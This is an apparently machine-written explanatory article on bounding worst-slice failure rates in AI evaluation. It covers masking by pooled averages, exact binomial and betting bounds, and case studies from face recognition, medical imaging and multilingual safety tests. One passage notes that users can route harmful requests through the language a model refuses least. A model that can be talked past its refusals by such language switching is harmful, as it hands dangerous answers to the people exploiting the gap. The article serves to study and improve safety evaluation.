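# How average scores hide failures in rare slices, and how worst-slice failure rates are bounded with limited tests

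## Slices, failure rates and test budgets

Developers and outside evaluators usually measure an AI system by running it on a set of test inputs, scoring each output and reporting the average. The average summarizes overall performance well, but it can hide frequent failures on a rare kind of input, because inputs that make up a small part of the test set hardly affect it. A system can score 98 or 99 percent overall and still get one in five requests wrong in a small class, such as requests in a less common language.

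The *Claude 4 1 System Card*, Anthropic's 2025 safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.1, reports a typical average. When tested with requests that clearly broke Anthropic's usage policy, over a wide range of policy topics, the model responded harmlessly 98.76 percent of the time, with a margin of 0.29 percentage points either way. That margin applies to the overall rate, so a reader can infer little from it about how often the model gave harmful answers on one particular topic.

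The usual remedy is to split the results and score each part separately. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, call this disaggregated evaluation when the parts are groups of people. Each part's score is less precise because it comes from only some of the tests. Herlihy and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, observe that even in moderately sized evaluation sets, samples shrink quickly once an evaluator combines several attributes. Firm claims about the worst part therefore have to rest on few tests.

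### Tests, failures and slices

A test consists of an input, the system's output and a score. The score is a loss, which is 1 when the system fails and 0 when it does not. The evaluator decides beforehand what counts as failure, such as a wrong answer or a harmful reply. Some evaluations instead give graded scores between 0 and 1. Evaluators can average those too, but formulas for the 0-or-1 case no longer fit exactly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) notes that they tend to overstate the uncertainty. The test budget, N, is the total number of scored tests an evaluator can obtain. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for estimating performance on small subgroups, attributes the scarcity of tests to the high cost of good evaluation data.

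A slice is a defined subset of the inputs. *Domino* (2022), a paper on finding such subsets automatically, defines each slice with a slicing function, which takes an input and its correct label and returns 1 if the pair belongs to the slice and 0 otherwise. An input can belong to several slices. For example, a medical question in Welsh belongs to both the medical slice and the Welsh slice. The arithmetic is simplest when the slices form a partition, so that every input falls in exactly one. Khodak and colleagues assume a partition and build it by combining attributes, so that two sexes and three age bands give six subgroups.

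Subgroups also need to be defined before testing, because an evaluator who defines them after seeing the results can always draw the boundaries around the failures. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for survey answers that language models generate in place of human respondents. It also recommends basing the subgroups on the decision at stake and reporting the worst group's performance next to the average.

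Write w_s for the share of slice s, meaning the fraction of all inputs that fall in it. In a partition the shares add up to 1. Write R_s for the slice's failure rate, the long-run probability that the system fails on an input drawn at random from that slice. (The statistical literature calls this quantity the risk.) The pooled failure rate R is the failure rate over all inputs together. With K slices, it is the average of the slice failure rates, weighted by share:

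R = w_1 R_1 + w_2 R_2 + … + w_K R_K

The worst-slice failure rate is the highest of the K rates:

R_max = max(R_1, R_2, …, R_K)

R depends on each slice's share of the inputs, but R_max does not. A slice with 0.1 percent of the inputs contributes very little to R, yet it can determine R_max by itself. R_max also depends on the list of slices. If an evaluator splits one slice into two, R_max can rise or stay the same but cannot fall, because at least one of the two pieces fails at least as often as the whole did. Some definitions of "worst" need no list, but they require different mathematics.

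### An assistant with one bad slice

Suppose an evaluator tests an assistant on N = 2,000 prompts drawn at random from its traffic, which divides into 20 slices. One of them, the bad slice, makes up 2 percent of the traffic, and the assistant fails on 20 percent of the prompts in it. The assistant fails on 1 percent of the prompts in each of the other 19 slices. The evaluator knows the slices but not their failure rates.

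The pooled failure rate is

R = 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.0098 + 0.0040 = 0.0138

or 1.38 percent. The worst-slice failure rate is 20 percent, more than fourteen times as high.

| | Share of traffic | True failure rate | Expected prompts | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad slice | 2% | 20% | 40 | 8 |
| Other 19 slices together | 98% | 1% | 1,960 | 19.6 |
| All traffic | 100% | 1.38% | 2,000 | 27.6 |

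About 40 of the 2,000 prompts come from the bad slice. The evaluator doesn't select prompts by slice, so the exact number varies by chance, usually between 28 and 52. An evaluator who can recognise the slices in advance could instead decide how many tests each one gets, which statisticians call stratified sampling.

### True rates and observed rates

The failure rates in the example are true rates, but in practice an evaluator sees only observed rates. If the system fails x_s of the n_s tests from slice s, the observed failure rate for that slice is x_s / n_s.

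The observed failure rate in a slice can be far from the true rate. If the true rate is 20 percent, a sample with exactly 40 prompts from the bad slice will contain 8 failures on average, but the count varies from sample to sample. In about 93 of every 100 such samples, it falls between 4 and 12, which gives an observed rate between 10 and 30 percent.

Miller treats test questions as random draws from an unobserved, infinite population of questions. The evaluator uses the mean score over the sample to estimate the mean over that population. For 0-or-1 scores, the standard error (roughly, how far the observed rate typically strays from the true one) is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the observed rate and n the number of tests. With the expected counts from the example's 2,000 tests, the standard error is about 0.26 percentage points for the pooled failure rate and about 6.3 points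 for the bad slice, so the tests measure the bad slice's rate far less precisely.

That formula is valid only if the tests are independent. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has several questions about each passage of text, and a system that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error was about three times as large. The formula applies to the 2,000 prompts in the example because they are drawn independently, but it would not apply to 20 prompts from one user's long conversation.

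A language model may also answer the same prompt well on one occasion and badly on the next. R_s averages over the randomness in both the choice of prompts and the answers.

A failure rate also has no clear meaning until the evaluator names the population it describes. In *New Report*, a February 2026 notice, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider margins of error because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. R and R_s are generalized rates because they cover all the prompts the assistant will meet, of which the 2,000 are only a sample. The sample must also come from the right population. Anthropic ran its policy tests only in English, so the 98.76 percent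 is no evidence about requests in other languages.

### What an upper bound guarantees

A slice in which the evaluator saw no failures may still have a true failure rate well above zero. To decide whether the slice is safe enough, the evaluator therefore needs an upper bound on the true rate rather than the observed rate. An upper bound is a number, computed from the test results, that lies at or above the true failure rate with a stated probability, called the confidence level. The confidence level is written 1 − δ (delta), so 95 percent confidence means δ = 0.05. The theory goes back to Neyman's *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937), which gives the example of a buyer who wants an upper limit on the percentage of defective goods in a batch.

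A crude rule shows how a few tests can bound a slice's failure rate. A tester runs 14 tests on the slice. If the system passes all of them, the tester reports that the failure rate is at most 20 percent. If it fails any, the tester reports that the rate is at most 100 percent, which is always true.

With this rule, the evaluator is wrong only if the true failure rate is above 20 percent and the system still passes all 14 tests. If the true rate is just over 20 percent, the system passes each test with probability just under 0.8, and all 14 with probability just under 0.8^14, or about 0.044. At higher failure rates, the chance is even smaller. The evaluator therefore makes a false statement less than 5 percent of the time, whatever the true rate is, so the rule gives a valid upper bound at 95 percent confidence. Better rules also use the number of failures, so they discard less information.

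Evaluators usually have a tolerance, the highest failure rate they will accept. Certifying a slice means concluding, with a controlled chance of error, that its failure rate is below the tolerance. With a tolerance of 20 percent, passing 14 out of 14 tests would be enough to certify a slice.

The 95 percent describes how reliable the rule is over many uses, not the chance that a particular certificate is true. If the evaluator applies the rule to 1,000 slices and the system fails 25 percent of the time on each, the probability that a slice passes all 14 tests is 0.75^14, or about 0.018. About 18 slices will pass, and the evaluator will state that each has a failure rate of at most 20 percent. All 18 statements will be false. The rule still meets its 95 percent guarantee, because its statements about the other 982 slices are true, though useless. But anyone who took one of the 18 certificates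 to mean a 95 percent chance that the slice was acceptable would be badly wrong.

Neyman held from the start that the true value is a constant, so once the sample is drawn, the probability that the bound covers it is either 0 or 1. He compared the statistician to the organiser of a game of chance. The organiser knows how often the bank will win over a long series of games, but learning where the roulette ball stopped in one game does not help the organiser guess how the gamblers had bet.

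People still make this mistake. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of studies that tested people's understanding, found that some answers researchers had presented as correct were doubtfully worded. For example, a 1999 study by Ferrill and colleagues presented as correct the statement that a confidence interval estimates where the true mean "is likely to reside". Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) go further in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, arguing that confidence theory is redundant at best, and unwise at worst, as a basis for reasoning from data.

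Their objection has less force for an evaluator than for a scientist who wants to know what to believe about one quantity. The evaluator must accept or reject many slices over many releases, and so needs a rule that seldom accepts a bad one. Morey and colleagues themselves describe Neyman's theory as a means of controlling error rates. To get a probability for one particular slice, the evaluator would also have to assume how failure rates are spread before any testing (a prior distribution). *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, makes that point and adds that the 95 percent figure holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. Here those assumptions include random sampling from the right population and accurate scoring.

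### What the evaluator needs to know

Real test sets often contain very few tests for individual slices. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) reports an attempt to certify a system separately for each user intent, such as checking a calendar, with a tolerance of 10 percent and 90 percent confidence. On one data set, only one of eight intents qualified. It had 167 examples, and the certificate covered only the 60.7 percent of requests on which the system was confident enough to answer. The other seven intents had 32 to 78 examples each, and the method needed about 120. On a second data set, the largest intent had 16 examples and no intent qualified. For a typical deployment with 10 to 20 intents, the paper recommends certifying the average and monitoring individual intents without a formal guarantee.

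In the example, that advice would give the evaluator a certificate for the pooled failure rate of 1.38 percent but none for the slice where the assistant fails 20 percent of the time. The first question is why the pooled rate gives so little sign of that slice. The second is how low an upper bound the evaluator can put on the worst slice's failure rate with 2,000 tests, about 40 of them in the bad slice, without knowing which of the 20 slices is the bad one.

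## How an average hides a failing slice

The pooled failure rate does limit how often a slice can fail, but for a small slice the limit is very loose. R is the sum of the products w_s R_s over all the slices, and none of those products can be negative, so R is at least as large as any one of them:

R ≥ w_s R_s, and therefore R_s ≤ R / w_s

In the example, R is 1.38 percent and the bad slice's share is 2 percent. The slice's failure rate could therefore be as high as 0.0138 / 0.02, or 69 percent, if the assistant never failed anywhere else. If a slice's share is below 1.38 percent, the formula gives more than 100 percent, so the assistant could fail on every prompt in that slice and the pooled rate could still be 1.38 percent.

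In practice the limit is even looser, because the evaluator has only an estimate of R. Suppose the assistant fails on 28 of the 2,000 prompts, close to the expected number. A 95 percent upper bound on R is then about 1.9 percent, and dividing by 0.02 gives a limit of about 95 percent on the bad slice's failure rate.

The evaluator can also learn little about the bad slice from the size of the pooled rate. If the assistant failed on only 1 percent of the prompts in that slice, as it does elsewhere, R would be 1 percent instead of 1.38 percent. With 2,000 tests, that difference is about one and a half standard errors, so chance could easily produce it. The evaluator also has no reason to expect a rate of 1 percent. An assistant that failed 1.38 percent of the time in every slice would produce the same number of failures on average.

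### Passing a pooled audit

Many evaluations end in a decision to accept or reject the system, depending on whether its pooled failure rate is below a tolerance t. Suppose the system fails at a rate p_G in one slice with share w, and at a lower background rate p_0 everywhere else, with t somewhere between the two. The pooled rate is

R = (1 − w) p_0 + w p_G = p_0 + w (p_G − p_0)

and it stays below t whenever

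w < (t − p_0) / (p_G − p_0)

When this masking condition holds, a slice can fail more often than the tolerance allows while the system as a whole meets the tolerance. If the evaluator in the example accepts a pooled rate of up to 2 percent, the condition is w < 0.01 / 0.19, or about 5.3 percent. The bad slice's share is 2 percent, so it meets the condition. At that share, the slice could fail almost 51 percent of the time before the pooled rate reached the tolerance.

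deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, a preprint on how regulators could certify AI deployments, derives the same condition and calculates how often such a system would pass an audit. In his synthetic study, the system fails 15 percent of the time in one slice and 2 percent of the time elsewhere, and the tolerance is 5 percent. The auditor draws tests at random from all inputs and certifies the pooled rate at 97.5 percent confidence. With 400 tests, the system passes if it fails no more than 11 of them.

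| Slice's share | Pooled failure rate | Chance of passing, 400 tests | Chance of passing, 1,600 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.13% | 0.849 | 1.000 |
| 2% | 2.26% | 0.801 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 2.65% | 0.628 | 0.998 |
| 10% | 3.30% | 0.330 | 0.910 |
| 20% | 4.60% | 0.042 | 0.090 |

These are exact binomial probabilities for an imagined system. All five shares meet the masking condition, which here allows any share below about 23 percent. Running more tests makes the system more likely to pass, because the pooled rate is below 5 percent and a larger sample makes that easier to establish. Every certificate would be true of the pooled rate, but a slice failing at three times the tolerance would go unnoticed.

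deVadoss concludes that the pooled audit is no evidence at all about the slice. That is right for small slices but too strong for large ones. If the pooled rate is below 5 percent, a slice with a 20 percent share cannot fail more than 25 percent of the time. Once the share is 5 percent or less, the certificate leaves every failure rate possible.

### Where real failures fall

The arithmetic shows that an average can hide a failing slice, but not that it usually does. Audits of real systems have repeatedly found that failure rates differ between kinds of input. If the rates were equal, the average would be enough, because it would match the failure rate of every slice.

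The best-known case is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that classified faces as male or female. Buolamwini and Gebru found that existing collections of test faces were mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they built a more balanced one from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They labelled each face by sex and skin type, with a dermatologist deciding the skin types, and compared error rates across the four resulting subgroups.

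| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the faces but accounted for more than 60 percent of each program's errors. Splitting the faces by sex or skin type alone would have shown only part of the problem. IBM's program, for example, had an error rate of 20.3 percent for all women and 22.4 percent for all darker-skinned people.

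The gap remained when Buolamwini and Gebru looked only at the South African photographs, which were of consistent quality and included people of many skin types. They did this to check whether poorer photographs from some of the other African parliaments explained the gap. In the South African set, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and nobody else.

Buolamwini and Gebru could choose their subgroups in advance because sex and skin type were obvious ones to check. In medical images, an important slice may have no label, because a single diagnosis can cover several visually distinct kinds of case and nobody has recorded which image shows which kind. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019).

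In one of their tests, a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays missed 1.9 percent of 643 fractures. A radiologist then labelled the fractures by location and appearance. The model had missed 8.9 percent of the cervical fractures (those in the neck of the thigh bone) and 10 percent of the subtle ones. The differences were statistically significant, but the counts are small. There were 38 subtle fractures, so a 10 percent miss rate means about four missed cases.

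Their second, more alarming case is a widely copied chest X-ray model for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. About 80 percent of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain, so those patients were already being treated.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues scored the model by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model scored 0.87 on pneumothorax overall and 0.94 on cases with a drain, but 0.77 on cases without one, where the patient was untreated and the condition can be fatal.

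*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examines models that read mammograms. One kind of abnormality, architectural distortion, raised the risk of a missed finding even after accounting for breast density, race and age. Density affected false alarms but had no significant association with missed findings. An evaluator looking for the worst slice therefore has to decide first which kind of failure to count.

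Current language models can also fail far more often on one topic than they do overall. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for requests that clearly broke the usage policy. The model responded harmlessly 97.84 percent of the time, so its pooled failure rate was 2.16 percent. On requests about illegal and controlled substances, it failed more than 25 percent of the time. A slice's failure rate can be at most R / w_s, so this topic can have made up at most 2.16 / 25, or about 8.6 percent, of the test. The results hardly differed across seven languages, so an evaluator who split them only by language would have missed the problem.

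Failures can be even more concentrated when they are very rare. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned school mathematics problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions from each template. Three fairly small models answered each version several times, and a version counted as a failure for a model if its majority answer was wrong. For some model-template pairs, one value in one slot accounted for most of the failures.

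| Model | Value in the slot | Share of versions | Share of failures | Slice rate relative to pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 1 cup of water in a ratio | 6.7% | 86% | 13 times |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | the fraction 2/7 | 3.2% | 82% | 25 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | a field of 35 units | 11.1% | 81% | 7 times |

The last column is each value's share of failures divided by its share of versions, assuming all values are equally common. The errors were also repeatable. For instance, when the problem specified one cup of water, the Qwen model kept converting cups into teaspoons unnecessarily.

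The researchers picked these striking cases after seeing the failures. Majority voting also makes failures look more concentrated because it removes occasional slips. On another template, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed more often, about 2.6 percent of the time, and its failures were spread much more evenly. The slice rates in the table can also be low in absolute terms. The pooled rate for gpt-oss-20b on its template was 0.03 to 0.14 percent, depending on the number of votes, so even 25 times that rate is below 4 percent. But few evaluators would have thought to list "problems containing 2/7" as a slice. Kim and colleagues use the concentration of failures to direct later tests towards likely ones.

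### New versions and new mixes

Developers often use the pooled rate to compare a new version of a system with the old one. That comparison can hide a slice that has become much worse. Suppose a new version of the assistant fails half as often in the 19 good slices, 0.5 percent of the time instead of 1 percent, but twice as often in the bad slice, 40 percent instead of 20. Its pooled failure rate is

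R = 0.98 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.0049 + 0.0080 = 0.0129

or 1.29 percent. The old version's rate was 1.38 percent, so the new version looks slightly better. Since the other slices have 49 times as much traffic as the bad one, an improvement of half a percentage point there makes up for a loss of up to 24.5 points in the bad slice.

The pooled rate can also change when the system stays the same. If the bad slice's share of the prompts grows from 2 to 4 percent, the old version's pooled rate rises from 1.38 to 1.76 percent. If the test set leaves the slice out, the pooled rate falls to 1 percent.

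*Gender Shades* reports that darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 percent of the people in IJB-A, a US government collection of test faces, and lighter-skinned men made up 59.4 percent. If IBM's program had the same error rate for each subgroup on IJB-A as on the parliamentary photographs, its pooled error rate would fall from 12.1 to about 5.1 percent.

Language model tests can have the same problem when they average across languages. *LSR* (2026), which introduces a safety benchmark for West African languages, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 percent of harmful requests in English but only 35 to 55 percent in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. If requests in those four languages made up 1 percent of a test otherwise in English, and the model refused 45 percent of them, its overall refusal rate would still be about 89.6 percent.

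An English-only test gives every other language a share of zero. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older and smaller model, gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts but gave 5 to 8 unsafe answers to translations of the same prompts in each of five other languages. The samples are too small to show which of the five is worst. Evaluators also cannot assume that the rarer language is the weaker one, because *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found 22 model configurations that were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data.

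How far a new mix can move the pooled rate depends on how much the slices differ. deVadoss proves that the change is at most

d × (R_max − R_min)

where R_min is the lowest slice failure rate and d is the fraction of traffic that has to move between slices to turn one mix into the other. When the bad slice grows from 2 to 4 percent of traffic, d is 0.02, and the change is at most 0.02 × 0.19, or 0.38 percentage points. The actual change, from 1.38 to 1.76, is exactly that.

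A developer who chooses the test mix can take advantage of this. deVadoss simulated 500 deployments, each with eight kinds of input, in which the developer told the auditor how common each kind was. When there was no penalty for misreporting, overstating the share of easy inputs raised the average chance of certification from about 2 percent to 48 percent.

The worst-slice failure rate does not have this weakness. A weighted average can never exceed the largest number in it, so

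R ≤ R_max

for every mix of the same slices. An evaluator who certifies that every slice fails less than 5 percent of the time has also certified that the pooled rate will stay below 5 percent, however the traffic shifts between them. The certificate stops being reliable if users start sending a kind of input that none of the slices covers, or if the inputs within a slice change.

### The case for the average

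A good argument for using the average anyway is that it reflects the total number of failures. Over a million requests, the assistant in the example will fail about 13,800 times. Another assistant that failed 2 percent of the time in every slice would have a worst-slice rate of 2 percent instead of 20, but it would fail 20,000 times. Choosing it to improve the worst slice would mean accepting 6,200 extra failures per million requests. By the same reasoning, the new version of the assistant is better than the old one because it fails 900 fewer times per million.

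The argument works if all failures are equally harmful, if the mix of inputs stays the same and the evaluator knows it, and if no group of users is entitled to a minimum standard of its own. At least one of these conditions is often false.

deVadoss assumes equal harm in his own model, and notes that adding weights for severity would be straightforward. The chest X-rays show why they can matter: missing an untreated collapsed lung is much worse than missing one that already has a drain in it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues argue that this is common in medicine, because serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones.

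Even a small difference in harm between failures can reverse a decision. The new version of the assistant fails less often than the old one, but it does more total harm if each failure in the bad slice is more than about 1.23 times as harmful as a failure elsewhere. Scoring each failure by its harm and averaging those scores gives the expected total harm without slices. But if the worst harms come from a rare slice, that average depends heavily on a handful of tests, and 2,000 prompts may measure it badly.

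The mix of inputs also has to stay close to what the evaluator assumed. The new version has fewer failures than the old one only while the bad slice makes up less than about 2.4 percent of inputs. Its share is now 2 percent, so a launch in one more country could make the new version the worse choice.

Users can deliberately change the mix of harmful requests. Someone who wants a dangerous answer can translate their request into whichever language the model refuses least often, so the relevant failure rate for that person is the worst slice's.

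At the pooled rate, a user whose requests follow the overall mix would meet about one failure in every 72 requests. If the failing slice is a language, someone who writes only in that language meets one failure in every five. The total number of failures is the same whether they are spread across all users or fall mostly on people who write in that language, so the total can't be used to judge whether the distribution is fair.

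Kutzner and colleagues argue that researchers should report validity separately for subgroups because consequential decisions often affect those groups most. Testing on relevant subsets is also an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, according to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*.

This reason does not apply to every slice. Nobody has a right to good performance on problems containing 2/7. If those failures are no more harmful than others and the mix of problems is stable, it is sensible to judge the system by its total failures. Where people do have a right to good performance, deVadoss gives the regulator two options. It can name the subgroups and make the company deploying the system pay for enough tests of each, which can take far more tests than a pooled audit, or it can say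 plainly that the guarantee covers only the average.

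## Bounding the failure rate of one slice

The most direct way to bound a slice's failure rate is to ignore every test outside the slice. In the example, that leaves the evaluator with about 40 prompts from the bad slice. Suppose there are exactly 40, and that the evaluator cares only about this slice. (Making claims about all 20 slices at once requires a correction.)

### No failures

If the true failure rate in the slice is p, the assistant passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls as p rises. The evaluator looks for the value of p at which it equals δ:

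(1 − p)^n = δ

1 − p = δ^(1/n)

p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

The last line is a valid upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure, by the same reasoning as in the earlier rule for 14 tests. For 40 tests at 95 percent confidence, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2 percent. For 14 tests it is 19.3 percent, just under the 20 percent in the earlier rule.

Taking logarithms of the first line gives n ln(1 − p) = ln δ. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is roughly −ln δ / n. At 95 percent confidence, −ln δ is 2.996, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 40 tests it gives 7.5 percent, slightly above the exact answer. At 99 percent confidence, the numerator is about 4.6.

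In the example, an assistant that fails 20 percent of the time on the bad slice would pass 40 tests in a row only about once in 7,500 tries. On a slice with a true failure rate of 1 percent, it would pass all 40 tests 67 percent of the time, but the evaluator could still claim only that the failure rate is at most 7.2 percent.

### Some failures

When the assistant fails k of the n tests, the upper bound is the value of p at which the probability of seeing k or fewer failures equals δ. Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934. Statisticians call the bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of an approximation.

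With 2 failures in 40 tests, the equation is

(1 − p)^40 + 40 p (1 − p)^39 + 780 p² (1 − p)^38 = 0.05

The three terms are the probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 failures. At p = 0.149 they are 0.0016, 0.0110 and 0.0377, which add up to about 0.05, so the upper bound is 14.9 percent, compared with an observed rate of 5 percent. Statistical software computes this bound directly as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

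The exact bound is conservative because failures come in whole numbers. If a slice's true failure rate is 10 percent, 40 tests give a bound below 10 percent only when there are no failures. That happens 1.5 percent of the time, well under the permitted 5 percent.

### Hoeffding's inequality and the betting bound

Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound that is easy to calculate by hand:

k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

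The second term depends only on the number of tests. It allows for scores as variable as they could possibly be, which for 0-or-1 scores means a failure rate of 50 percent. Rare failures vary much less than that, so the bound is much too high for them. The normal approximation, the other common choice, adds 1.645 standard errors to the observed rate. Here are the three bounds for 40 tests at 95 percent confidence:

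| Failures in 40 tests | Observed rate | Exact | Hoeffding | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 7.2% | 19.4% | 0% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 11.3% | 21.9% | 6.6% |
| 2 | 5% | 14.9% | 24.4% | 10.7% |
| 8 | 20% | 33.2% | 39.4% | 30.4% |

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, take a different approach, based on an imaginary game. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that the failure rate is R or higher. Each test multiplies the gambler's wealth by

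1 − ν (x − R)

where x is the loss on that test and ν (nu) is the stake, which the gambler chooses before seeing the result. With a stake of 1, a pass multiplies the wealth by 1 + R and a failure multiplies it by R. If the claim is true, the game is at best fair to the gambler, so the wealth has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. At 95 percent confidence, the evaluator can therefore reject any R for which the wealth passes 20. The upper bound is the lowest such R.

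After 40 passes with a stake of 1, the wealth is (1 + R)^40, which reaches 20 when R is 7.8 percent. This is close to the exact bound of 7.2 percent from the zero-failure formula. A stake of 1/(1 − R) would give exactly 7.2 percent, because the wealth after 40 passes would be (1 − R)^−40, but a single failure would reduce the wealth to zero. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) caps the stake at 1 and makes it larger when the scores so far have varied less.

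The choice of bound matters most when the tolerated failure rate is low. The next table gives the number of tests an evaluator must run, with no failures, to certify a slice at 95 percent confidence.

| Tolerance | Exact | Betting, stake of 1 | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 17 | 38 |
| 10% | 29 | 32 | 150 |
| 5% | 59 | 62 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 302 | 14,979 |

Zhou and Wang also compared the bounds when failures do occur. They simulated 200 samples of 200 tests each, with a true failure rate of 10 percent. The average upper bound was 18.7 percent with Hoeffding's inequality, 15.6 percent with the betting bound and 14.3 percent with the exact bound. There is little reason to use a bound other than the exact one for 0-or-1 scores.

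### Why the normal approximation fails

For the same 200 tests, the normal approximation gives a bound of about 13.5 percent when the observed rate is 10 percent. This is lower than the exact bound because the approximate bound falls below the true rate more often than it should. When the true rate is 10 percent, this happens about 9 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

The approximation gets much worse with smaller samples and rarer failures. When the assistant passes every test, the estimated standard error is zero, so the upper bound is also zero. If the true failure rate in a slice is 1 percent, the assistant will pass all 40 tests 67 percent of the time, and the supposed 95 percent bound will be wrong each time it does. The approximation assumes the observed rate follows a symmetrical bell curve, but a failure count that is usually 0 or 1 has a lopsided distribution.

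*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated language-model test results for true accuracy rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 100 percent. With 100 questions, nominal 95 percent intervals from the normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies in large samples, contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time. That figure averages over rates where the approximation works well and rates where it works poorly, so it understates the problem for an evaluator whose slices mostly have failure rates near zero.

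Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide and prefer either the Wilson score interval, a better approximation, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. Their advice suits an evaluator who wants intervals that contain the true failure rate 95 percent of the time on average, but it is less suitable for certification. After 40 passes, the one-sided Wilson bound is 6.3 percent, but a slice with a true failure rate just above that has a 7.3 percent chance of passing all 40 tests. The Bayesian bound is 7.0 percent, and the corresponding chance is 5.4 percent, much closer to the intended 5 percent. If a regulator needs the chance of a wrong bound to stay below 5 percent for every possible slice, the exact bound is the better choice, despite being slightly wider.

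### Graded scores

The exact bound works only for 0-or-1 scores. If a grader gives an answer a loss of 0.3, there is no count of failures to put in the formula. Hoeffding's inequality and the betting bound work for any loss between 0 and 1, where they bound the average loss. The betting bound is usually the better choice because it is tighter when scores vary little.

Normal-theory intervals can also be unreliable for graded scores, particularly skewed ones. In *Spark-LLM-Eval*, Mitra (2026) found that a standard 95 percent interval on simulated skewed data contained the true average 88.7 percent of the time with 50 observations and 94.2 percent with 1,000.

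An evaluator can also choose a cut-off beforehand, count every loss above it as a failure, and use the exact bound. The result covers how often losses exceed the cut-off, but not how large they are.

### The chance of passing

An upper bound protects against certifying a bad slice, but a good slice may still not be certified. With 40 tests and a tolerance of 10 percent, the evaluator can certify the slice only if it has no failures, because a single failure raises the bound to 11.3 percent. A slice with a true failure rate of 1 percent will go uncertified a third of the time, and one with a true failure rate of 2 percent more than half the time.

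deVadoss calculates how many tests a slice needs to have a good chance of passing. His tolerance is 5 percent, with δ = 0.025. At that level 72 tests are enough if the system passes them all, but a slice that truly fails 2 percent of the time would do so only 23 percent of the time. To certify such a slice with probability 0.8, the evaluator needs 312 tests, of which the system may fail up to 8.

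Statisticians call this probability the power of the test, and it depends on a guess about the true failure rate. The closer that rate is to the tolerance, the more tests the slice needs. In the example, getting 312 prompts from a slice with 2 percent of traffic would take about 15,600 random prompts, almost eight times the evaluator's budget. An evaluator who plans only for zero failures will refuse many acceptable slices, so a refusal alone doesn't show that a slice is bad.

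### Going through the pooled rate

The evaluator can also bound the slice's failure rate using all 2,000 tests, since R_s ≤ R / w_s. If the assistant passes them all, the pooled failure rate R is at most 0.15 percent. Dividing by the slice's share of 0.02 gives a bound of 7.5 percent, almost the same as the 7.2 percent from the slice's own 40 tests.

By the rule of three, the pooled bound is about 3/N, and dividing it by w gives 3/(Nw). Nw is the expected number of tests in the slice, so the result is about 3/n again, and the other 1,960 tests don't tighten the bound.

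Failures outside the slice loosen the bound derived from the pooled tests. Suppose the assistant passes all 40 tests in the slice but fails 20 of the others. The pooled bound rises to about 1.45 percent, and dividing by 0.02 gives a bound of more than 70 percent for the slice. The bound from the slice's own 40 tests is still 7.2 percent. To learn more from tests outside the slice, the evaluator has to assume something about how the slices resemble each other.

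### Clustered prompts

All these bounds treat the tests as independent, so they can be too low when several prompts come from one template, document or user.

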